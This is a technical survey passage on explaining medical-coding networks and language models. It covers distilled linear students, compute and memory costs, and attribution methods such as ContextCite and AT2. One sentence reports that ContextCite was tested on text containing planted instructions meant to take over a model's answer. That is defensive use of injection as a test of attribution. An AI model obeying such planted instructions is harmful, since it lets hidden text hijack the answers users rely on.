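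| Model | Parameters | Size at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Students for 50 codes, zeros included | 2.5 million | 10 MB |
| CAML | 6.14 million | 25 MB |
| MultiResCNN | 11.9 million | 48 MB |
| RAC (estimate) | 23 million | 92 MB |
| ClinicalBERT | 113.8 million | 455 MB |
| Students for 8,922 codes, zeros included | 446 million | 1,784 MB |
| Students for 8,922 codes, 1% of coefficients nonzero | 4.5 million | 36 MB |

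The student is so large because its codes share no parameters. CAML represents each word with 100 numbers shared by all codes and adds only 101 numbers per code. The student has a separate coefficient for each word in each code, or 8,922 numbers per word. It is larger than CAML once there are more than about 105 codes. Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022), in *PLM-ICD*, put the number of codes in the American version of ICD-10 at about 140,000. Students for all of them would take up 28 GB, while CAML would need an extra 14 million parameters, or 57 MB, for its code vectors.

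The L1 penalty can make the file much smaller, because the file can leave out coefficients that are zero. It must then record which word each remaining coefficient belongs to, which takes another four bytes. If 1% of the coefficients remain, each code keeps 500 words, and the whole set has 4.5 million coefficients at eight bytes each, or 36 MB. That is still larger than CAML but well below RAC. The student could keep up to about 340 words per code and be smaller than CAML, or up to about 1,290 and be smaller than RAC.

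Neither distillation study reports how many coefficients were zero, so the 1% is only an illustration. A low share of nonzero coefficients is plausible for RAC's student, since its penalty should remove most rare words and most of the vocabulary is rare. The penalty on DR-CAML's student was ten times weaker. Anyone with the fitted models could count the nonzero coefficients.

A reviewer can check the 500 words behind one code in an afternoon, but even the sparse version has 4.5 million coefficients, and nobody will check them all. Being able to inspect the model is therefore useful for only a few codes at a time.

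### Work per note

The student's speed advantage is much clearer. For each distinct word in the summary, the student looks up the word's coefficient for every code and adds it to that code's score. A summary with 600 distinct words needs about 5.4 million additions, and far fewer if most coefficients are zero.

For an input of 4,096 tokens, RAC needs about 84 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, which is roughly 16,000 times the student's work. The two convolutional layers account for about 7 billion of these and label-wise attention for 22 billion. The four self-attention layers account for the other 55 billion, mostly because every token's vector interacts with every other token's. If the software didn't pad short notes to full length, an average summary of 1,485 tokens would need about 21 billion.

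But these numbers are small for modern hardware. A graphics card that sustains a trillion such operations a second would finish RAC's 84 billion in 0.08 seconds, and an ordinary processor at a tenth of that speed would take under a second. Li and Yu measured 108.7 documents a second for CAML and 70.9 for MultiResCNN on Tesla P40 graphics cards. MIMIC-III contains roughly 52,700 discharge summaries from more than a decade of intensive care at one hospital. At those speeds, CAML would process them all in about eight minutes and MultiResCNN in about twelve.

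Larger networks are slower but still manageable. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) timed pretrained transformers that convert a discharge note into a vector for a separate classifier. Three processed nearly every note in under 40 milliseconds on an RTX A4000 card, even at 8,000 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters took up to a second on the longest notes.

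Transformers can also avoid much of the computation needed to compare every pair of tokens. PLM-ICD splits inputs of up to 3,072 tokens into segments of 128 and compares tokens only within a segment, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 24. Huang and colleagues trained it on a single GTX 3070, a consumer graphics card.

A coder spends many minutes on each chart and wouldn't notice whether the suggestions took a millisecond or a second to compute. The student's speed would matter on very weak hardware, or if software recalculated the codes at every keystroke while a doctor wrote the note.

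### Memory for the attention weights

Kim and colleagues also warn that attention-based explanation for transformers causes compute and memory problems in production. The table of label-wise attention weights is a likely source. With 8,922 codes and 4,096 tokens, it has 36.5 million entries, which take up 146 MB per note at 32 bits per entry. A batch of 16 notes would need 2.3 GB.

The software can discard almost all of these weights, because a coder sees snippets only for the codes the network predicts. That is about 16 codes per note, and their weights take 0.26 MB. The software also doesn't have to hold the full table in memory at once. Each code's weights depend only on that code's vector and the position vectors, so processing 500 codes at a time gives the same result and takes 8 MB.

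The network computes these weights to make its prediction, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. Showing a snippet adds only the search for the four tokens with the highest average weight. The network needs the compute and memory that Kim and colleagues describe just to run, so a hospital would not avoid them by leaving out the explanations.

Training needs more memory because the software must keep the attention weights for every code until it has calculated how to adjust the parameters. Wu, Zeng and colleagues measured this memory use for several networks with label-wise attention in *A Pseudo Label-wise Attention Network for Automatic ICD Coding* (2021). Training on 16 notes at a time, with 2,500 words per note, took about 1,000 MB more for every additional 1,000 codes. One copy of the attention weights for 1,000 codes would take 160 MB, so training evidently stores several arrays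 of that size.

Hardware requirements vary a lot between networks. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023) retrained published coding networks on the larger MIMIC-IV database. CAML ran on one 16 GB card and PLM-ICD on two. MSMN, another attention network, needed more than 32 GB and ran on an 80 GB card.

Wu and colleagues reduced the memory needed by replacing the separate attention weights for 8,907 codes with 256 shared sets, which each code combines in its own proportions. Training memory fell from 84.4 GB to 24.2 GB with 128 notes at a time, and micro F1 improved. The change makes the evidence for a code harder to extract, because the code no longer has its own weights over the text. One could blend the 256 sets in the code's proportions and highlight the result, but the network applies a nonlinear function to the summary from each set before combining them, so the blend would not exactly describe even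 the network's last steps.

### Fitting the students and keeping them current

At three minutes per student, fitting all 8,922 would take 446 hours on one processor, or about seven hours on 64. Judging by the times Li and Yu report, training CAML takes a little over ten hours (85 passes through the data at 438 seconds each) and training MultiResCNN takes about seven and a half. Fitting a full set of students could therefore take as long as training the network, though on cheaper machines.

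The hospital must also run the network over the training notes and save its outputs. For 47,724 summaries, the outputs are 426 million probabilities, which take up 1.7 GB. CAML could produce them in about seven minutes.

All of this has to be repeated whenever the network changes. An updated network comes with new attention weights, but a student keeps reproducing the old version until someone refits it. If a vendor updates the network without telling the hospital, the student's snippets will gradually stop matching the predictions they are shown with. Regularly comparing the two models' codes on new notes would reveal the larger changes, and running the student for this takes almost no compute.

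One advantage of separate students is that the hospital needs to fit only one more if the network learns a new code and its other predictions stay nearly the same.

### Access to the network

Attention snippets for individual codes require label-wise attention, which HAN lacks. The hospital must also be able to read the attention weights for each note, which a commercial product may not allow.

The best practical argument for distillation is that training a student model requires only the notes and the network's outputs. A hospital that buys its coding software can therefore build a student without the vendor's help.

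The hospital needs sufficiently detailed outputs from the software, though. Both distillation studies used probabilities for every code. If the software returns only its final list of codes, the hospital has only ones and zeros, whose log-odds are infinite. It could still fit a logistic regression to the software's decisions, but it would lose information about near misses and the software's confidence. A list of the 20 highest probabilities would help, but would leave the rest unknown.

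### Replacing the network or running beside it

A hospital gets a small, fast model with exact explanations when it replaces the teacher model with the student model. The hospital then needs no graphics card, but has to accept the student's lower accuracy.

A hospital with ordinary computers would lose more than it gained by replacing RAC with its student. On average, the student puts 1.1 fewer correct codes in its top eight than RAC does. Finding a missing code in a long record can take a coder minutes, while the student saves at most about a second of computing. Replacement makes more sense where a rule requires the displayed reasons to be the basis of the decision, or where a clinic uses a few dozen codes and has only old machines. Even then, the student would have to be more accurate than a logistic regression, which is just as small and fast.

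If the student runs beside its teacher, the hospital keeps the network's accuracy but has to store both models, run the network on every note and refit the student whenever the network is updated. The student adds little computation or memory at run time, because it needs to supply coefficients only for the 16 or so codes the network predicted. These coefficients take up 3.2 MB even with the zeros included. But the student's fidelity to the network matters again, and the hospital must decide what to show when the two models disagree on a code. If the network has usable label-wise attention, its attention weights are available with almost no extra computation and no second model.

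So running a student beside the network is mainly worthwhile when the hospital can't access the network's internals. Attention weights are then unavailable, and a student that often disagrees with the software may still be the only explanation of it that the hospital can produce without many extra queries to the vendor.

A student described as small can also be a language model rather than a linear one. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a language model with about 2 billion active parameters to replace a statistical model that estimates how much an advanced mathematics course raises a pupil's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. The language model gives its own estimate and explains it in prose. It takes up 10.3 GB on disk, nearly six times as much as the full set of linear students stored with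 every zero included, and needs about ten seconds per answer on a laptop. A compressed version takes up 3.6 GB.

Pan and colleagues consider this easy to deploy, and for their purpose it is. A school counsellor can type a question in plain language, and the pupil's record never leaves the machine. But here too, the replacement did not fully reproduce the original model's results. The language model's estimates correlated at 0.71 with the original's on real data, and it recommended the course to all 1,834 pupils in the test set, including the 34 for whom the original advised against it.

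## Attention weights and linear surrogates combined in language models

A language model can answer a question about a discharge summary in free text, without choosing from a fixed list of codes. It therefore has no label-wise attention, and no separate output for each code that a linear student could copy. Two recent methods adapt linear models and attention weights to show readers which passages an answer came from. One fits a small linear model to the effects of deleting sentences, and the other learns which attention weights predict those effects.

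Both methods aim to find the text that influenced the answer, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call contributive attribution in *ContextCite*. They distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which aims to find text that supports the answer. If a model misreads "no sign of pneumonia" and answers that the patient has pneumonia, no sentence supports the answer, but a contributive method should still identify the sentence the model misread.

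### A linear model for a single answer

ContextCite first splits the supplied text into sources, usually sentences. It makes a number of shortened copies of the text, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half. For each copy, it computes the probability that the language model would give its original answer to the question. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds of these probabilities, with an L1 penalty:

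$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the copy contains sentence *i* and 0 if it does not. The coefficient $w_i$ is the sentence's influence score.

Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" after reading three sentences. Sentence A reports consolidation in the left lung, B reports a course of antibiotics and C says that the patient lives with a daughter. Four shortened copies give these results:

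| A | B | C | Probability of "pneumonia" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Removed | 0.95 | 3 |
| Kept | Removed | Kept | 0.73 | 1 |
| Removed | Kept | Kept | 0.50 | 0 |
| Removed | Removed | Removed | 0.12 | -2 |

Without the penalty, only one linear model fits all four rows. It has a constant of -2 and coefficients of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so A influenced the answer most and C not at all.

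Ordinary regression needs at least as many copies as there are unknowns. ContextCite can use fewer because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and the penalty favours models with few nonzero coefficients. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, it used 32 copies of a text with 98 sentences. Two sentences had most of the influence, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects.

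ContextCite's linear model takes a list of which sentences remain in one document and predicts how likely one particular answer is. It doesn't work for other documents or questions, so it can't replace the language model. A distilled student, by contrast, predicts a code from the words of any new document. ContextCite's model is closer to LIME, but it gives every shortened copy equal weight, while LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

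The method could also explain a medical coding network. At the speed Li and Yu measured, CAML would process 32 shortened copies of a summary in about 0.3 seconds, and the same copies would work for explaining every predicted code.

### Two ways to score influence

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate influence scores with two measures. The top-*k* drop is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer when the *k* highest-scoring sources are missing:

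$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full text}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{text without the top } k).$$

In the example, removing A lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, so the top-1 drop is 0.64.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. It takes a set of random deletions and, for each one, adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer after each deletion. It is 1 if the sums rank the deletions in the same order as the probabilities do.

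With only 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods tested on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. Those methods included gradients, text similarity and attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, but did poorly on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Anyone relying on averaged attention would therefore need deletion tests to find out whether it worked on their model.

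*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later reported how well the linear form fits, with LDS values between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite across three models and the same three datasets. The fit is worse when the sources are single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. This dependence is also a problem for bag-of-words students.

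Another test of ContextCite used text with planted instructions designed to take over the model's response, so the cause of the answer was known. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs of the language model for every new answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, a method that needs less computation and uses the attention weights to predict the effects of deletions.

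Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Heads in the same model can attend to very different things. When Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and gave the length of a player's shortest field goal, one head attended strongly to the three distances mentioned in its answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. Averaging across heads mixes the useful ones with the rest.

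AT2 instead gives each head its own coefficient. For head *h* in layer *l*, it adds up the attention on all the tokens of source *s* and averages the total over the tokens of the answer. The result, $a_{lh}(s)$, is one feature of the source. The influence score is a weighted sum of these features:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s).$$

Suppose a model has only two heads. The first puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on sentences A, B and C, and the second puts weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The averaged weights are 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45, so C, the sentence about the daughter, ranks first. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 5 for the first head and 0 for the second, the scores are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and A ranks first.

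AT2 fits its coefficients to the effects of random deletions. In the main experiments, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry took 2,000 training examples and tried 32 random deletions on each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. They left the text in place and blocked the model from attending to the deleted tokens. For each deletion, AT2 predicts the effect by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the actual log-odds of the answer. The coefficients start out equal, so training begins with averaged attention.

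Once the coefficients are fixed, AT2 needs no deletions to explain a new answer. ContextCite needs 32 runs per answer, so after about 2,000 answers it has used as many runs as the 64,000 needed to train AT2.

#### What AT2 achieved

The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of questions and summaries. They also used it on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to find which of the model's written thoughts influenced its final answer. On top-5 drop and LDS, AT2 consistently beat gradients and averaged attention. It did about as well as linear models fitted to each answer with ContextCite's method, using a substantial number of deletions. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly.

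Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked on whole sentences. Which heads to trust therefore seems to depend mainly on the model rather than the task.

On an A100 graphics card, AT2 took less than half as long as one run of Llama-3.1-8B, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. It was also more than eight times as fast as the backward pass needed for gradients.

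Another experiment used the scores to improve answers. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset comes with several passages, only two of which are needed. The researchers kept the passages that AT2 scored highest, discarded the others and asked the question again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or by linear models with 32 deletions. The gain is useful evidence because it does not depend on either deletion measure, although the AT2 coefficients used here were trained on HotpotQA.

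These results clarify the dispute over raw attention. The weights contain enough information to predict the effect of deleting text, but someone has to delete some text and observe the effect first to learn which heads carry that information.

However, a head could receive a large coefficient without causing the answer, because it attends to the same text as another head that does cause it, much as in the metformin example. Changing a head's attention and observing the output is a better test. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) did this with four language models. For some heads that already attended to linguistically relevant pairs of words, increasing that attention improved the models' performance. Using gradients to choose which heads to test cut the computation by more than 96%.

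The evidence for AT2 has limits too. It comes from three fairly small models, and the coefficients are specific to one model, so a new model needs new training runs. AT2 learns to predict the effects of random deletions, and LDS measures almost the same ability on new examples, so a high LDS was to be expected if the method worked at all. The attention weights also reflect every word the model considered likely. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 and then writes "cat", some of its attention may have gone to text about dogs.

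*Tokengeist* (2026) compared simpler combinations of attention weights with ContextCite on a different task, tracing how earlier parts of a conversation with an AI agent led to later ones. On one benchmark, ContextCite had the higher F1 on two of four models (55.3 against 52.3, and 54.0 against 50.0). ContextCite needed 64 model runs per explanation, while the attention methods needed one.

#### The same features with a different target

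ExpNet, the method in *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), also learns how to combine attention heads, but from human judgement. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights from the last layer of a BERT classifier. Each of the 12 heads supplies two, one from the position BERT uses for classification to the token and one in the opposite direction. A small network with 16 hidden units turns these weights into an importance score. The network learns from texts in which people, or in some cases a language model, marked the words that justify the label.

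Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. Its F1 against human annotations was 0.398 for film reviews, 0.468 for grammatical errors and 0.473 for hate speech. The best of 13 other methods scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396.

ExpNet and AT2 differ mainly in what they learn to predict. AT2's scores are evidence of influence because it learns which text changes the output, while ExpNet learns which text people would mark, so its scores are evidence of plausibility. This would train ExpNet to ignore a ward heading even if the classifier relied on one. Mihaila also trained ExpNet only on correct predictions, though readers most need an explanation when a prediction is wrong.

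### Why the weights are often missing

AT2 needs the attention weights, but many systems never store them. To save memory and time, modern software often uses FlashAttention or a similar program, which computes the weights in small blocks and discards each block after using it to update the output.

In Llama-3.1-8B, each attention head has a weight for every pair of a token and an earlier token. A prompt of 8,000 tokens therefore has about 32 million weights per head, or about 33 billion across all 1,024 heads. At two bytes each, the full table would take up 66 GB, about four times as much as the model's own parameters. A server that handles many requests at once could not keep such a table for each of them.

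To explain an answer, AT2 needs only the attention weights in the rows for the answer's tokens, which take up about 3.3 GB for a 200-token answer. It can sum these weights by source as it computes them. With 300 sentences as sources, the final features take up about 0.6 MB.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry therefore save the model's internal vectors during the original run and recompute the weights they need. The speeds reported above include this step. The saved vectors still take up about 2.1 GB of memory for the 8,000-token prompt, but the server can delete them if nobody asks for an explanation. The problem is much smaller for the hospital coding networks in the earlier sections, because the evidence for a code comes from a single layer.

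### When deletion gives the wrong impression

Both methods define influence as the effect of deletion, so repeated evidence can make their scores misleading, as it does for comprehensiveness. In the earlier example of a summary with five mentions of pneumonia, suppose each mention is in its own sentence, and the log-odds of the answer are 3 if at least one remains and -2 if all five are deleted. A method that deletes one sentence at a time gives all five sentences a score of zero.

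ContextCite does slightly better because it deletes about half the sentences at once. Each mention matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one copy out of 16, so its coefficient should be about 5/16, or 0.31. But with 32 copies, there is a 36% chance that no copy leaves out all five, and ContextCite would then give them all a score of zero. AT2 might still highlight the mentions if a head it weights heavily attended to them, but this would overstate the effect of deleting any one of them.

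Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the linear model on deletions that were not used to fit it. They also describe a failure that this check would not reveal. If a language model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first. Deleting the birth date from the source text may hardly affect the second sentence, because the answer still contains the date.

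#### Facts the model already knows

A model may also not need a passage that states a fact it learned in training. Trinh and colleagues tested this with questions about cybersecurity. They trained each model further on a collection of documents, then gave it six passages per question, three from that collection and three based on documents it had not seen. They compared the influence scores before and after the extra training.

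The scores from ContextCite and two other deletion methods fell after the extra training, and the rankings changed too. Agreement between the rankings before and after was only 0.34 to 0.56 across all the methods and models, on a scale where identical rankings score 1. This is weaker evidence than the fall in scores. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so the rankings may have been too noisy to agree even without the extra training.

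Trinh and colleagues consider the low scores unfaithful because the passages support the answer, but this is debatable. If the model would have given the same answer without a passage, a low score correctly describes the passage's influence. The score misleads only readers who take it as a measure of support, though people checking an answer may well do so. The problem should be smaller for hospital records, since a model is unlikely to have learned an individual patient's diagnosis in training.

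The study also found that top-*k* drop and LDS favour methods that work by deletion, which estimate nearly the same quantities that these metrics measure. The methods ranked differently when the researchers scored them by whether the model could answer correctly with or without the chosen passages.

#### Measures that reward keeping more text

Some newer deletion tests blank out words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score, instead of removing the few highest-scoring words. This is meant to make the damaged text less unnatural. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the approach favours any method whose scores are high on average, because more of the text remains.

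On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention from the last layer kept 17. Random scores then beat attention on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.052 (higher is better in this version). Huang and Chan correct for this difference in length by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gives 0.81 and 0.16, which lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.49 without changing their order.

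After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested. Attention scored 0.493 on the first model and 0.461 on the second, close to the best methods (0.505 and 0.467). On comprehensiveness, attention was no better than random on the first model (0.768 against 0.779) and barely better on the second (0.507 against 0.499).

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies an attention-like weight by the effect of the token's vector on the output, much like the product $\alpha_n(\beta \cdot h_n)$ for CAML. It had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on the first model came from a single dataset, BoolQ, where the scores were several times larger than elsewhere. On the other four datasets, attention averaged 0.567, Grad-ELLM 0.550 and a random baseline 0.502.

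Top-*k* drop avoids this bias by removing the same number of sources for every method. It may still favour methods that select long sentences, since removing a long sentence takes out more text.

### Open models as proxies for closed ones

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its parameters and attention weights secret. A user could run an open model on the same text and treat its explanation as an explanation of the closed model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

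Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded each model's log-odds of "yes" over "no", then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the square of the Pearson correlation between the two sets of results.

| Comparison | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Predictions of two models | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence in two models | 0.451 |
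| Effects of deleting a word in two models | 0.168 |
| Averaged attention in two open models | 0.904 |
| Averaged attention in an open model and deletion effects in any model | 0.002 |

Two models can therefore give the same answers but depend on the same text to different degrees. This is direct evidence against the assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. Random noise does not explain the difference, because repeated measurements of the deletion effects agreed with an r² of at least 0.913.

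But the gap partly results from pooling questions with different answers. Two accurate models both favour the correct answer, which raises the agreement between their predictions across the pooled questions. Among questions with the answer "yes", the figures are 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for deletions. The gap disappears among questions with the answer "no", where the figures are 0.407 and 0.429.

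Attention does very poorly in the last row of the table, but the comparison is harsh. A deletion can push the answer towards "yes" or "no", while an attention weight is never negative, so even weights that perfectly matched the size of every effect could have an r² near zero. The study also combined the heads by fixed rules, such as taking the average or the maximum, rather than learning which heads to rely on. The result therefore doesn't contradict AT2, but it does show that similar attention in two models is poor evidence that they use the text in the same way.

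A proxy can still be useful on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of the passage had most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen chose the right one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it was right only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence did not help identify the questions on which it was reliable.

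Checking a proxy in this way requires probabilities from the closed model, so the study had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not provide any. A user who has these probabilities can delete sentences and query the closed model directly, so a proxy is useful mainly for saving queries after the user has checked it on a sample. The same is true for a hospital whose coding software reports a probability for each code.
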